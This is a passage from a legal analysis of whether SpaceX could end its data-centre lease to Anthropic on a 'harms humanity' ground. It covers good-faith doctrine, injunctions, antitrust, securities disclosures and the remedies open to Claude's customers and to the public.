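| If SpaceX is satisfied that Claude harms humanity | A reasonable owner's view where practicable, otherwise an honest one | Probably not |
| If SpaceX decides in its sole discretion that Claude harms humanity | An honest view, and sometimes a rational one | Possibly |

Under any of these wordings, SpaceX would also have trouble ending the contract over the July breaches, because it knew about them and kept signing agreements with Anthropic until October. A company that learns of a breach and carries on as usual may lose the right to end the contract over it. Commercial contracts often contain a clause to prevent this, and SpaceX's may have one.

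### What good faith requires

In most American states, both sides of a contract must act in good faith, even if the contract doesn't say so. In *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995), New York's highest court explained what this means for a company with discretion. A student's SAT score had risen by 410 points between two attempts, and the testing company suspected that someone else had taken the second test. Its terms let it cancel any score it had reason to question. The student sent evidence that he had been in the room, but the company didn't properly consider it. The court held that this broke the contract. It ordered the company to consider the evidence in good faith, but not to release the score.

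Under that ruling, Anthropic could send SpaceX records showing that a customer had caused the harm and that Anthropic had closed the customer's account. SpaceX would have to consider the records but could still conclude that Claude harmed humanity, as long as the conclusion wasn't arbitrary or a pretext for getting the machines back. Anthropic's lawyers would ask for SpaceX executives' emails about Grok's need for compute.

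The duty of good faith protects a tenant much less when the contract clearly allows what the owner did. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon Development* (1992), a tenant in San Francisco asked to sublet some space. The lease let the landlord respond by ending the lease and keeping any profit from higher rents, and the landlord did so. California's supreme court found no bad faith, because the lease expressly gave the landlord that right.

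Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, doesn't recognise a general duty of good faith in contracts. English law doesn't either, but English judges require a party with discretion under a contract to use it rationally. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), BP had decided that an engineer who disappeared from a tanker had killed himself, so it refused to pay his widow a death benefit. The UK Supreme Court ruled for the widow because BP had reached such a serious conclusion without good enough evidence. A supplier that accuses a model of harming humanity might face a similar standard in England, though judges there generally don't apply it to a plain right to end a contract on notice.

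### If the lease contains no such condition

If the contract has no harm condition, SpaceX couldn't defend an early shutdown by citing Musk's post, because a post on X before or after the signing doesn't ordinarily change a written contract between two large companies.

Anthropic's position gets much worse once SpaceX can end the contract by giving notice, since courts in most places wouldn't require a reason. *Carma* suggests that even wanting to rent the machines to someone else at a higher price would be acceptable.

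Anthropic could try to rely on Musk's friendlier posts. American courts sometimes enforce a promise made outside a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and refusing to enforce it would be unjust. But in his May post, which CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic* reproduces, Musk did not say how long the "reasonable off-ramp" would last. SpaceX could answer that Anthropic had excellent lawyers and several chances to amend the lease between May and October, so it should have put the promise there.

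### Keeping the machines on during the case

If Anthropic won its case a year after a shutdown, a court could award it money, but by then it would already have cut its research or lost customers. An injunction would protect it in the meantime by ordering the owner to keep supplying the machines while the case continues.

Damages might also be small compared with the loss. Suppose SpaceX wrongly cited harm to end the lease immediately in June 2027. It could have lawfully ended the lease with 90 days' notice, so a court would usually compensate Anthropic for only those 90 days. If replacement machines cost twice as much, Anthropic would pay an extra $3.1 billion a month, or about $9.3 billion over the 90 days. If it couldn't find replacements, it would want compensation for lost profits, which cloud contracts commonly exclude or cap.

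To get an injunction from a federal court before trial, Anthropic would have to show that it was likely to win and would probably suffer harm that money couldn't repair. The judge would also weigh the hardship to each side and the public interest. Parler failed this test when it sued Amazon, though its platform carried violent posts and its contract was weak.

SpaceX would argue that Anthropic, with well over $100 billion in cash and credit, can survive until the trial and can keep serving its customers by postponing research. Anthropic would reply that nobody can put a price on falling six months behind OpenAI. Courts often treat harm as irreparable when it is too hard to measure, so this is probably Anthropic's better argument. Anthropic could also quote SpaceX's letter to the SEC and argue that if compute is so scarce that SpaceX could easily lease the building to someone else, Anthropic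 can't easily buy more.

The public interest could decide the case either way. Judges would be reluctant to make SpaceX run a model that had just helped kill people, whatever the contract required. If SpaceX's evidence of harm was weak, businesses' reliance on Claude would count in Anthropic's favour.

A judge can issue a temporary order within a day or two in an emergency, but a fuller ruling takes longer. Parler waited ten days for one after suing, and Anthropic waited 17 in its California case against the government. With 90 days' notice, Anthropic would have time to get a ruling before SpaceX shut off the machines. If SpaceX shut them off overnight, Anthropic would have to ask the judge to make SpaceX turn them back on, possibly after another customer had started using them.

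### Competition law and a rival that owns the building

SpaceX competes with Anthropic, so Anthropic might also argue that a cut-off was an illegal attempt to weaken Claude. Such a claim would be hard to win under American law. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improper means, but even a monopolist may normally choose its customers.

*Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985) is the main exception. One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its competitor, even at full retail price. The competitor's market share fell from about 20 per cent to 11. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because it had given up good business for no convincing reason except to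 hurt its competitor.

The Court narrowed the exception in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a case about a telephone company accused of giving competitors poor access to its network. The Court placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of the law. The ski company's conduct was suspicious because it had ended a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement, which suggested that it would accept losses now to have less competition later.

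Anthropic would therefore have to prove that SpaceX had a monopoly or was close to getting one, which would be very difficult. OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which puts the total at about 12 to 17 million H100 equivalents. SpaceX's 615,000 would be around 4 or 5 per cent of that. SpaceX has built a great deal since, but American courts seldom find a monopoly below half of a market. Anthropic could propose a narrower market, such as large blocks of Nvidia chips available within three months, but it would have to persuade a judge that developers have no substitute.

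Anthropic would then have to show that SpaceX gave up profit to hurt Claude. If SpaceX re-let Colossus for the same rent or more, it wouldn't have given up any profit. If it used the machines to train Grok, it would have an ordinary business reason for the cut-off. The case would most resemble *Aspen Skiing* if SpaceX left the machines idle, or refused to rent to Anthropic at a price it accepted from Google, another competitor. The letter to the SEC would help SpaceX on this point but hurt it in the argument over an injunction.

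EU law is somewhat friendlier to customers, but it still applies only to a dominant company. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use the only nationwide home-delivery service, which belonged to a much larger competitor. The European Court of Justice set three conditions for requiring access: the refusal must be likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access, it must have no objective justification, and the service must be indispensable. The small publisher could still sell through shops or the post, so the service wasn't indispensable. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft would probably defeat its claim.

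In 2025 the same court relaxed *Bronner* in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. A dominant company that builds a digital platform for others to use may break the law by shutting somebody out, even if the platform isn't indispensable. Anthropic could argue that SpaceX opened its data centres to other developers in a similar way. But the case concerned software, which Google could open to one more app without removing another, whereas SpaceX can't give the same chip to two developers at once.

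Competition law could also punish suppliers for acting together. A joint refusal by SpaceX, Amazon and Google would hurt a reckless developer far more than SpaceX's refusal alone. But the three companies compete with one another in renting out compute, and with Anthropic in selling models, so an agreement not to supply Anthropic could be an illegal boycott. Their legal risk would be lower if each made its own decision after a public finding by a regulator or an independent panel.

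### What securities filings reveal

Claude users who want to know how secure their service is can read what Anthropic and SpaceX tell investors. Both companies have disclosed terms including the rent, the 90-day notice period and the dates from which either side may use it. Anthropic also warned in its draft prospectus that its business could suffer if suppliers' compute were "curtailed, repriced, or terminated", as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

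The filings are hard for customers to use. Between late September and mid-November, news organisations gave several totals for Anthropic's computing commitments. Reuters gave at least $518 billion, and Fortune gave $542 billion to $567 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion after Anthropic left the overall figure blank in its October prospectus. Anthropic then published its total of $900.9 billion in November. Most of these figures differ because they cover different contracts and periods, and few customers would take the time to reconcile them.

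By the end of October, SpaceX hadn't named Anthropic in any filing since its June prospectus. Its quarterly reports refer to "Customer B", which overtook the US government as SpaceX's largest customer, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). The reports describe the period before either side may give notice as "generally, a number of months". Readers could work out more from Anthropic's own filings, but only after Anthropic decided to sell shares. Until then, the public had to rely on SpaceX's documents and Musk's posts.

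The filings are weak evidence that the harm condition doesn't exist. A company that sells shares to the public can be liable if its prospectus leaves out a fact that investors need. Anthropic described the periods before January and March 2027 as non-cancellable, and the published summaries mention no exception for harm to humanity. If SpaceX could shut down a third of Anthropic's compute on that ground, Anthropic's lawyers would have had good reason to mention it. But they might have thought the possibility too remote to matter, or that the general warning about suppliers covered it.

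The contracts would settle the question. SpaceX argued in June that it didn't depend on Anthropic enough to have to file them. Anthropic has since apparently become its largest customer, so the SEC could reasonably ask again. Even if SpaceX had to file the contracts, companies are allowed to black out sensitive terms first, and the SEC's rules exist to help investors price shares. Investors, like a hospital that uses Claude, want to know whether the service could stop. No rule requires SpaceX to tell them when it would stop the service, which is what a person worried about Claude being misused would want to know.

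### People outside the contract

A business that relies on Claude can protect itself a little by choosing where to buy it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their own clouds, and these sales used roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic may not be able to move this compute to research. A customer that buys Claude from Amazon is therefore less exposed to a cut-off by SpaceX and to Anthropic's choices about what to cut, though it still depends on Amazon. Keeping an account with a second developer protects against more kinds of trouble, but the business must then test everything twice.

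Legal remedies are much weaker. Suppose SpaceX shuts down the machines it leases to Anthropic and a clinic's appointment system stops working. The clinic can complain to Anthropic under their contract, but that contract probably limits what Anthropic owes for interruptions. The clinic usually can't sue SpaceX for breaking the lease, because American courts let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give them that right, and commercial contracts often exclude it. Suing SpaceX for negligence would probably fail too, because courts seldom award damages to an outsider who has lost only money.

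A competitor's customers have tried competition law before. In *Trinko*, a New York law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T sued Verizon for treating AT&T badly. The firm lost because Verizon had no duty under the Sherman Act to treat its competitors better. Three of the nine justices would have rejected the case without reaching that question, because the firm's injury was only a consequence of AT&T's. The clinic would be in much the same position, since its injury would be a consequence of Anthropic's.

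People who want SpaceX to cut Claude off have even fewer options. If the harm condition exists, it gives SpaceX a right that nobody else can require it to use. A federal court also won't hear a case from a member of the public who merely fears what Claude might do, because plaintiffs must show a concrete injury of their own that the court could remedy.

Someone already injured could sue, but would have trouble holding a compute owner responsible. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub argued that Twitter, Google and Facebook had helped the group by letting it use their services. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew the group used their platforms, but they had treated it like any other user and hadn't knowingly given substantial help to the attack. A compute owner is further removed than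 Twitter was, because it supplies the developer, who then supplies the user. A victim would have a better case if the police had told SpaceX about a particular plot and the company had kept the machines running anyway.
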